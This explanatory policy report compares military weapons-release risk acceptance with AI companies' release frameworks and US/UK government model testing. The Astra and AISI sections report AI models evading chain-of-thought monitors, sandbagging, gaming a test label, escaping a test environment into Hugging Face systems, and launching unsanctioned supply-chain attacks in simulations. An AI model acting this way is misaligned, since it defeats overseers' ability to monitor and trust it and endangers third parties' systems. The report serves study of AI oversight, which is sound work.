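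A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results. The figures in its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The letter from Warren's office cites the same audit but gives a starting figure of 126. The number of programs on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, although GAO gives several reasons for the drop.

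GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Some staff were overseeing types of weapon they had no expertise in. They told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Officials may therefore approve weapons without knowing about faults that testers missed.

The staff also worried that the services could use a faster buying route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some tests. DOT&E oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on that route in February 2026, according to the letter from Warren's office.

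Congress responded in December 2025 by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. It also barred the Secretary from cutting seven testing activities before October 2027 unless he sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days.

By the end of July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross had demanded an explanation. The stated reason, according to *Пентагон закрыл доступ к отчетам об испытаниях оружия* (24 Канал, 2026), was a fear that adversaries could use AI to exploit the reports. The Director must still give Congress an unclassified version. The lawmakers argue that Congress always meant the public to see it too, but the provision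 they quote does not require publication.

### Four laser vehicles sent abroad

According to dates from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, the Army deployed four Stryker armoured vehicles carrying an air defence laser in 2024, before it had an approved plan for testing them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | The Army's rapid capabilities office delivers four prototypes to an air defence unit at Fort Sill, Oklahoma |
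| January 2024 | Army Aviation and Missile Command issues an urgent materiel release |
| February 2024 | The Army deploys all four vehicles overseas |
| March 2024 | DOT&E places the program under its oversight |
| By November 2024 | All four vehicles are back in the United States |

The prototypes had passed acceptance tests by the contractor and the government, but the program had no test strategy that DOT&E had approved. Defence Blog's *US Army tests laser air defense system in combat zones* reports DOT&E's view that adequate testing of the vehicles' capabilities would not begin until they came home or the Army fielded more of them. The Army therefore accepted a large gap in its knowledge as well as any faults it knew of.

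DOT&E names the command that issued the release but not the officer who made the decision. The release could not have required the Director's concurrence, because the program came under oversight only after the vehicles had left. DOT&E planned to publish its early fielding report in fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024, so the report would have come out in the last weeks of the deployment at the earliest.

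The Army limited the danger by sending only four vehicles and bringing them all back within about nine months. It fielded an earlier, missile-armed version of the vehicle on a much larger scale. DOT&E's *IM-SHORAD* reports that the Army first wanted a full operational test of that version, but prepared for an operational assessment instead after an agreement with DOT&E in February 2020. A regiment received its first four vehicles in April 2021 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). DOT&E's classified assessment followed in August. DOT&E said publicly that the Army still had to overcome "several challenges" to demonstrate that the vehicle was effective.

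The regiment had all its vehicles by late 2022. By June 2024 the Army had barred soldiers from using Hellfire missiles, one of the vehicle's main weapons, on the vehicles they already had because of safety concerns. Breaking Defense (2024) reported a plan to replace the Hellfire launchers with a second set of Stinger missiles starting in late fiscal 2026, more than five years after soldiers received the first vehicles. It did not report who had accepted the risk of carrying Hellfires, or whether anyone knew of the problem when the vehicles were delivered.

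### Is the signature worth anything?

One criticism of the military model is that the acceptor wants the weapon. The Army's new release policy makes this problem worse. In the laser case, one Army organisation delivered the prototypes and another released them. Now the executive responsible for delivering a weapon also decides whether it is fit to release. The Army argues that the old process caused decades of friction and that the new one keeps the same safety standards. The Army has a point, because an executive who has to deal with the consequences of a bad release has a reason to avoid one. But a missed delivery date is visible at once, while a fault may take years to appear, and the executive may have moved on by then.

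Signing can also become routine. An official who renews an urgent weapon's status every two years may start copying the previous justification, particularly if nothing has gone wrong, and a small testing office is less likely to notice. This suspicion is reasonable but not established. One could test it by counting how often officials refuse a release or send it back for more work, and how many accepted risks later led to accidents.

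The people in danger have less say on the urgent route than on the ordinary one. A High or Serious risk normally needs the user community's formal concurrence, but the urgent instruction requires the decision authority only to consult that community. The commander who requested the weapon may also be the one who speaks for its users. Civilians have no representative on either route. The troops endangered by the weapon may also die waiting for a better one, so the program manager has to assess the risk of delay.

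The best reply to these criticisms is that a signature at least identifies someone to question and leaves a record to examine. In the dispute over the testing office, Hegseth had ordered the cuts in a dated memorandum, so Warren and Norcross could send him 26 questions about it, including what analysis supported the claimed savings of more than $300 million a year. But they could not make him answer well, and as of May 2026 the department had not provided any justification for the reorganisation. A record is also of little use to outsiders who cannot see it. In the laser case, a member of the public who wanted to question the acceptor would first have to find out which officer in the command had made the decision.

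### What would work for a privately owned product

Much of this system does not depend on who owns the product, so a legislature could impose it on a private company. It could require the company to name an acceptor, give users a list of known hazards, and make a new decision after a year based on the accidents so far. It could also keep the company's own employees out of the decisive tests, as is done with a weapons contractor's employees, and have an independent tester send its findings to the legislature unedited.

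The limit on early production could also apply to AI models, where the nearest equivalent to a small first batch is access for a few selected partners. A law could let a developer give them early access while the wider release waited for an outside report. This would not work if the partners received downloadable weights, because any one of them could copy the weights for everyone else.

Other parts of the system work because the government is the buyer. The Pentagon can decline to field a weapon, demand test data in the contract, and order crews to follow precautions. It could bring all four laser vehicles home because it controlled them all. An authority that was not the buyer would need a statute giving it access to the evidence and the power to refuse or recall the product.

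Someone other than the developer would also need to judge whether a release is urgent. A developer might argue for skipping tests because its model could find software flaws before attackers do, and it might be right, but it would also profit from an early release. Under the rapid acquisition statute, only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary, neither of whom works for the contractor, can declare the emergency.

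## Who decides on a release inside an AI company

When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a frontier model, the company's CEO accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the CEO, or a person the CEO designates, all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the CEO decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Both companies wrote these safety frameworks themselves and can change them.

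| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the risk assessment? | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Internal subject experts |
| Who recommends? | Safety Advisory Group | No formal body, though colleagues and usually outside experts comment |
| Who decides? | CEO or the CEO's designee | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What can the board do? | Reverse the decision | Approve or reject the risk assessment, in one special case |
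| Who approves changes to the framework? | CEO or designee, on the advisory group's recommendation | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

### The chain of decision

At OpenAI, staff run automated tests on a new model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a "Critical" one opens a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

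If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the measures against each, how well they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards.

The advisory group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. The leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them, but a release does not have to wait for either.

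Anthropic assesses risk at each release and also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly released models. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether any release that depends on it goes ahead. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors to the board. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer both applies the policy and decides what it means when its wording is unclear.

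Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached one of the framework's "critical capability levels" would go on general release only after a corporate governance body had found the safety case adequate. The framework did not name the officials on that body.

### When the remaining risk is low enough

Under its framework, OpenAI will not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework does not specify what probability of harm would be low enough, or how confident the decision-maker must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that without a stated level of assurance this "isn't much of a commitment".

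A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under its firmer rule, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risks exceed "acceptable risk levels" unless it adds safeguards that bring them down. The company also records why it finds the risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that justification, much as a military risk acceptance is tied to a particular configuration of a weapon. The framework's tiers describe what a model can do, but not how much risk is acceptable once the safeguards are working.

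The two OpenAI documents also set different thresholds for harm. The governance framework covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. An accident that killed 200 people would meet that definition but fall well short of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework. The meaning of OpenAI's "acceptable" risk therefore depends on which document it comes from.

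Anthropic's standard is a "strong argument". For example, if a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But this is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations unilaterally. It expects to meet this one but does not guarantee it.

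Anthropic commits to explaining whether it believes the risks of its own releases are "justified by corresponding benefits". The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but for drugs that other companies sell. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic had promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

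In August 2025 xAI, now SpaceXAI, published a numerical threshold for release, under which its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a threshold stated in words, but this one offers weak protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give about a 51% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51).

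### What a competitor's release can change

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than that developer. The last condition prevents two developers with the same rule from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each must remain more protective than the other. However, one careless developer can still lead all the others with this rule to relax their safeguards.

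Anthropic's equivalent is "marginal risk analysis", the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is the special case in the table above, and the only case in which the policy requires them to approve a risk assessment. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company can use these reports to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high and still proceed.

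The weakness of any marginal argument is that every developer can use it. If ten companies offer similar models, each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would change little, even if the ten together pose a large risk. Meta's 2025 framework included a version of this argument because it defined danger by whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so an ability that rivals already offered might not count.

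Anthropic's commitments also become stricter in two situations that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research, it promises to delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that kind of argument, it promises to match or exceed their safeguards. But Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

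### Changing the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic can each change their own framework, so neither needs a waiver like the one Congress gives the Pentagon for urgent weapons. At OpenAI, the executive who accepts the risk also makes the final decision on changes to the rule for accepting it. Anthropic separates these roles. Its CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

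Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny. For example, the April update gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Between versions, the company may depart from the safeguards described in a Risk Report if it tracks and reports any noteworthy change, generally in the next report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the policy's central principle is trust, because Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

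On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Its 2025 framework required it to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that point, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on 18 August.

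On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and described the safeguards such a model needs (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). It released the model two days later. In the meantime it had paused internal work on Astra that did not comply with its new safeguards, so the threshold did affect its actions. But it released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning, and it both set the standard and judged whether Astra met it.

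Accounts also conflict over who prepares the assessments. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### An acceptance record for GPT-6 Astra

The closest public equivalent to a military risk acceptance is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and known risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains enough detail to fill in part of a military-style record.

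The military standard covers only unintentional harm, so the hazard here is an accident in which a user gives Astra an ordinary task and the model breaks into somebody else's computer system while doing it. OpenAI had reason to take this seriously because, earlier in the summer, its models had got out of a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

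In the record below, "blank" means that neither the safety overview at the head of the card nor the Preparedness Framework supplies the entry.

| Entry | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Astra breaks into an outside system without authorisation, and monitoring fails to stop it |
| Severity | **Blank** for this hazard. OpenAI rates the model's cyber capability as Critical, which is a rating of ability. A break-in that could kill someone or cost $10 million would be Catastrophic on the military scale |
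| Probability | **Blank**. The overview gives only a comparison: about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks |
| Safeguards | Training to respect security boundaries, and automated monitoring whenever outside users' tasks involve tools |
| Evidence that they work | Mixed results from tests of the monitors, described below |
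| What remains | Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. The overall risk level is **blank** |
| Who accepted it | Name and date **blank**. The framework assigns the decision to the CEO or a designee |
| Who concurred for those exposed | **Blank**. The framework creates no such role |

The monitoring evidence is the most informative part of the card. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server and checked whether its monitors detected the attacks. A monitor with access to everything the model did caught every successful attack. A monitor that read only the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, missed some attacks once Astra had information about the monitoring, even though nobody had told it to hide. In some of those cases, the model attacked without writing any reasoning.

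OpenAI also instructed Astra to deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. The monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch this behaviour if the model attempted it covertly. A model that can hide its abilities can appear safer in other tests than it is. For a similar reason, OpenAI treats the absence of observed failures as limited evidence. Its other tests found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate security restrictions.

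The probability entry would be hard to fill in even if none of the 54,000 simulated tasks had involved a break-in. Dividing three by the number of trials, as for the munition, would give a 95% upper bound of 1 in 18,000 per task. That falls in the military's Remote band, where a Catastrophic hazard is a Serious risk. But if users gave Astra a million tasks, the same bound would allow about 56 break-ins, which would make the hazard Frequent over the life of the product and the risk High. The simulation also used OpenAI's own coding tasks, and outside users may ask for very different things.

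A military program office could not leave the entry empty, because the Pentagon's software rule counts unfinished work as a High risk where the strictest checks apply. OpenAI has followed a similar principle in rating abilities, treating models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. The public record does not show whether it did the same for the risk remaining after safeguards.

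Anthropic gives more of the probabilities, though in words rather than numbers. The headings of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, include the claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Readers can dispute these estimates, but two people may take "very unlikely" to mean very different probabilities.

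The equivalent record for Anthropic's November release spans more than one document. The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 presents alignment risk as a change from an earlier assessment, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The release also requires two decisions to accept risk. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The residual risk of Fable depends on how well its safeguards hold, while that of Mythos depends more on which organisations Anthropic gives access to.

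### The company gains and outsiders bear much of the harm

The main objection to leaving the decision with the developer is that the developer's costs and benefits differ from everyone else's. In a hypothetical case, releasing a model now instead of waiting for another safeguard would earn a company an extra $200 million but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million. If the company has only $50 billion to lose, its own expected loss is at most $50 million, so the early release is profitable in expectation for the company even though the expected damage exceeds the gain. An executive who counts only the company's money could choose the early release without being reckless.

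The military has a related problem, because the officials who accept a weapon's risk also want the weapon. But they don't earn revenue from it, and a representative of the troops must concur before they accept a Serious or High risk. Neither company's framework gives a comparable role to anyone representing the company's users or third parties, such as a hospital whose computers a model might attack.

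One reply is that a serious accident would ruin the company's reputation. The Hugging Face incident gives this some support, because OpenAI introduced strict controls on training and testing afterwards, although Axios reports that it stressed the measures were not simply a reaction to the incident. Concern for reputation restrains a company most when everyone can see whose model caused the harm. If criminals use several models to plan an attack, investigators may never establish which one mattered.

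Companies also have reason to be careful because people harmed by a model can sue. As the Wyeth case showed, even a regulator's approval does not necessarily protect a manufacturer from liability. But OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, and damages on that scale could exceed what a developer or its insurers could pay. Liability should therefore deter moderate harms better than the catastrophes that the safety frameworks mainly address.

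The companies have a stronger case on technical knowledge, but it supports having them run and explain the tests, not having them decide on the release. OpenAI's staff noticed that Astra's perfect score on one hacking test was probably inflated, because in one task the model had recalled and used a different, already known flaw. In a biology test, staff reading the records found that some versions of the model had used a label left in the test software to work out how many correct answers to expect. An outside official who saw only the scores would have missed both problems. Drug companies also know their products best, but the FDA still decides whether to approve them.

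Without an external approver, the remaining safeguards are internal. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, accepts anonymous complaints that it has broken its policy, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation on capability levels, and can report suspected violations. These measures make it harder for an executive to hide a bad result, but the people who raise concerns still depend on the company for their jobs. The most useful evidence would be a count of the releases that a board or safety officer had delayed or refused, but neither framework requires the company to publish one.

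Anthropic accepts part of the objection. It writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

### The five questions applied to a company's own decision

Neither framework requires an outsider's consent. Anthropic's Trust comes closest to an exception, because it is separate from management and must sometimes approve a Risk Report. But the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and the board could remove the approval requirement after consulting the Trust, without needing its agreement. The board of OpenAI Ireland, which oversees these risks for European purposes, is also part of the OpenAI group.

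Outside evaluators see some of the evidence. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research. The companies themselves decide what counts as safe enough, even where the law requires them to publish their frameworks. Their executives also hold the power to refuse a release, as does OpenAI's board, which can reverse the executives' decisions.

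The answer is a partial yes only for the question about who accepts the risk. OpenAI's framework refers explicitly to accepting risk and assigns that responsibility to a position, and Anthropic's policy identifies two officials who decide. For Astra, the responsibility therefore fell to Sam Altman, as OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designated. The framework does not require OpenAI to disclose which of them accepted the risk, or to publish a signed statement of the risk they accepted.

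## What US and UK government testing does and does not decide

Government institutes in the United States and Britain test many frontier models before release, often with more access than any customer gets. Neither institute can stop a release. The developer decides whether to hand over the model and what to do about the results. If a company truthfully describes a model as "tested by the government", officials had a chance to look for certain dangers in it, but they were not asked to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

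### The two institutes

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023. A US executive order created a counterpart the same year, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The US institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated both agreements. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By November it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

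CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency within the US Commerce Department. It has about 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year, according to Gold in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates that the UK's AISI has more than three times the staff and almost six times the money, which would put its budget near $90 million. AISI is a research organisation within a government department, not a regulator.

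### How a test runs

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The May 2026 agreements, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, allow the government to evaluate a model before and after its public release. Developers often supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators can see what the model would do for a user who bypassed the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

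CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks", and the examples in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A hospital could not infer from a good result on those subjects whether the model gives sound medical advice.

NIST's announcement of the agreements mentions no minimum testing period and no duty on the developer to wait for the results or fix what the evaluators find. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding within government of what the models can do. Testing therefore gives the developer feedback and the government information, but the developer has no further obligations unless it has agreed to them.

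Developers may not see the results of one US government test. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a separate, classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share those assessments with developers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

AISI also depends on voluntary access. It has run the same kinds of cyber tests since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains, so its main advantage is that it can compare a new model with older ones on equal terms. It also publishes more of its work on American models than CAISI does.

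The US government has restricted what CAISI can publish. In May 2026 CAISI deleted its announcement of the three new agreements a few days after posting it. Gold's sources told CNN that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with the coming executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI publish where possible, since open findings help other researchers.

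The pause was either partial or temporary, because CAISI's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. That assessment could not have been a condition of release, because the developer had already published the model's weights. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. The public may therefore know that an American model went through federal testing but be unable to find out what the testing involved.

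### Claude Mythos Preview: the same test on two versions

AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a step up from earlier models. Mythos solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI also tested it on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range required 32 steps to take over a company's network. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished it before, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

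The simulated network had no security monitoring and no staff defending it. AISI therefore left open whether Mythos could do the same to a well-defended company.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed the range called "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts.

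Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still outperform the older one by at least this much on the first range about 18% of the time. The result on the second range is better evidence of progress, because the newer version did something there that no earlier model had done.

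A government test result, like a military risk acceptance, applies only to the configuration that was tested. Within a month, Mythos changed enough under the same name for AISI to publish a new result. Anyone relying on a government test needs to know which version the evaluators had and whether the developer released that version.

### GPT-6 Astra: attacks that nobody asked for

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra bears on the hazard that was hardest to rate from OpenAI's own safety overview, that the model breaks into somebody else's system while doing an ordinary task. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that, before the model's public release, it asked Astra to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched whether the model would attack targets outside the exercise. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims by tampering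 with software they will later install.

No real system was at risk, because AISI used a tool called Petri, in which other language models simulate the whole computer environment. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity, to measure what the model would attempt without them.

GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations (Constantin, 2026). It created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. AISI found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, two earlier OpenAI models, did.

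The 29.2% figure is the share of simulated hacking exercises in which Astra attacked with its classifiers off. Copying it into the blank probability entry of a military-style record would be a mistake, because most users do not give a model hacking exercises and the released product has its classifiers on. The test measures the danger that the safeguards have to contain, not the residual risk. Estimating the residual risk also requires an estimate of how often the classifiers and monitors would fail.

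AISI also examined part of that question. OpenAI's system card for Astra has a section on AISI's alignment tests and another on AISI's evaluation of "monitorability", meaning how well an overseer can tell what the model is doing.

The same caution applies to AISI's later *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December. AISI built a company network called Zero Energy, put its design through a security review, and did not plant a way in. Both Astra models solved it. This answers the possible complaint that designers of cyber ranges leave a hole for the model to find. But AISI again disabled the models' cyber safeguards and warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

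### Did the findings change a release?

The best public evidence that government tests lead to changes comes from the developers. Transformer observed in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none that CAISI found. A developer that knows about a weakness before release can fix it, and has a reason to because AISI may publish its findings. But the public usually has to rely on the developer's account of whether it fixed the weakness and whether the fix was good enough.

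Timing provides a weak independent check on whether government testing decides releases. Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos Preview when AISI published its April results, so their publication cannot have caused the restriction, though AISI may have influenced Anthropic privately beforehand. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. On 28 September, AISI published its finding that the model carried out supply-chain attacks more often than its predecessors. AISI had done the testing before release, so its results may have led OpenAI to strengthen a safeguard, but they did not prevent the release.

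CAISI's findings seem to have mattered even less in 2026, when the Commerce Department blocked Mythos and Fable. CAISI apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome and attributed it to a contest among people with access to the president. Although CAISI is part of the department that issued the block, nobody in the government had to take its findings into account.

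### When the White House asked to go first

On 24 September 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. One senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and gave a second reason: "Because they’re American companies".

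Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. Politico took this as a sign that Anthropic was going along with the request. Anthropic declined to comment, but it said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access.

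On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had withdrawn the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's help, so OpenAI, at least, was cooperating with AISI by December.

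The episode lasted less than three weeks in public, but it showed that AISI needs the developer's consent to get access to a model, and that the developer may listen to its own government first. The White House made only a request. AISI still could not insist on seeing Mythos 5.1, regardless of how good its tests were or how much British hospitals and banks might have wanted the results.

### Would a British statute help?

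The UK government said in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Two years later, AISI still lacked direct regulatory powers, as Transformer noted. It does have influence, since it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of regulators, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser.

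Parliament could give AISI a right to see models before release, which would make its access less dependent on developers' goodwill. It could also require developers to answer AISI's findings in writing, which would show whether the tests had changed anything. Neither measure would make AISI an approving authority, because a developer could answer the findings and release the model anyway. AISI would become one only if the law also forbade release without its consent.

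Even a right of access might not have helped in September, because Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, and a British duty that applied to models released in Britain would not have covered it. A model used only in America can still help someone attack a computer in Manchester. Parliament could write a wider duty, but it would be hard to enforce against a foreign company that was not selling the model in Britain, particularly if the company's own government objected.

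The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a US House committee took up in June 2026, would make CAISI harder to sideline by writing its existing role into law and raising its budget to $20 million. According to Transformer, CAISI would mostly keep doing what it does now, with a little more money and stability.

### Is it better for the tester to have no veto?

Part of the case for voluntary testing is that it encourages candour. Developers now give CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards removed. If the same officials could block a release, developers would have good reason to hand over only what the law required. AISI can also be more candid, because it could publish an unfavourable finding about Astra without having to defend it in court as grounds for a ban.

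Voluntary testing can also adapt quickly. NIST wrote that it had drafted its agreements to be flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI. AISI went from two cyber ranges to the much harder Zero Energy within the year, without a regulator having to rewrite a rule first. Some tests need the government regardless of what the law requires. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that only the government can properly measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

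A veto can also produce evidence, which weakens the argument about access. A drug company that hides a study from the FDA risks losing its approval, while AISI received nothing on Mythos 5.1 and could do nothing about it. Voluntary access probably yields more from a cooperative company, and much less from one that has something to hide or is under pressure from elsewhere.

People can easily mistake a government test for an approval. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases. Yet Transformer, a specialist publication, describes the administration as "delaying then approving" GPT-5.6. If AI policy specialists use the word, a hospital manager choosing software may well assume that somebody approved the model. A survey of buyers could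 establish how common this assumption is.

Astra's developer could accurately have advertised the model as "tested by the UK government before release", even though the government's testers had found that it launched unauthorised attacks more often than the models it replaced. A company can describe a model as "tested" whether the results were good or bad.

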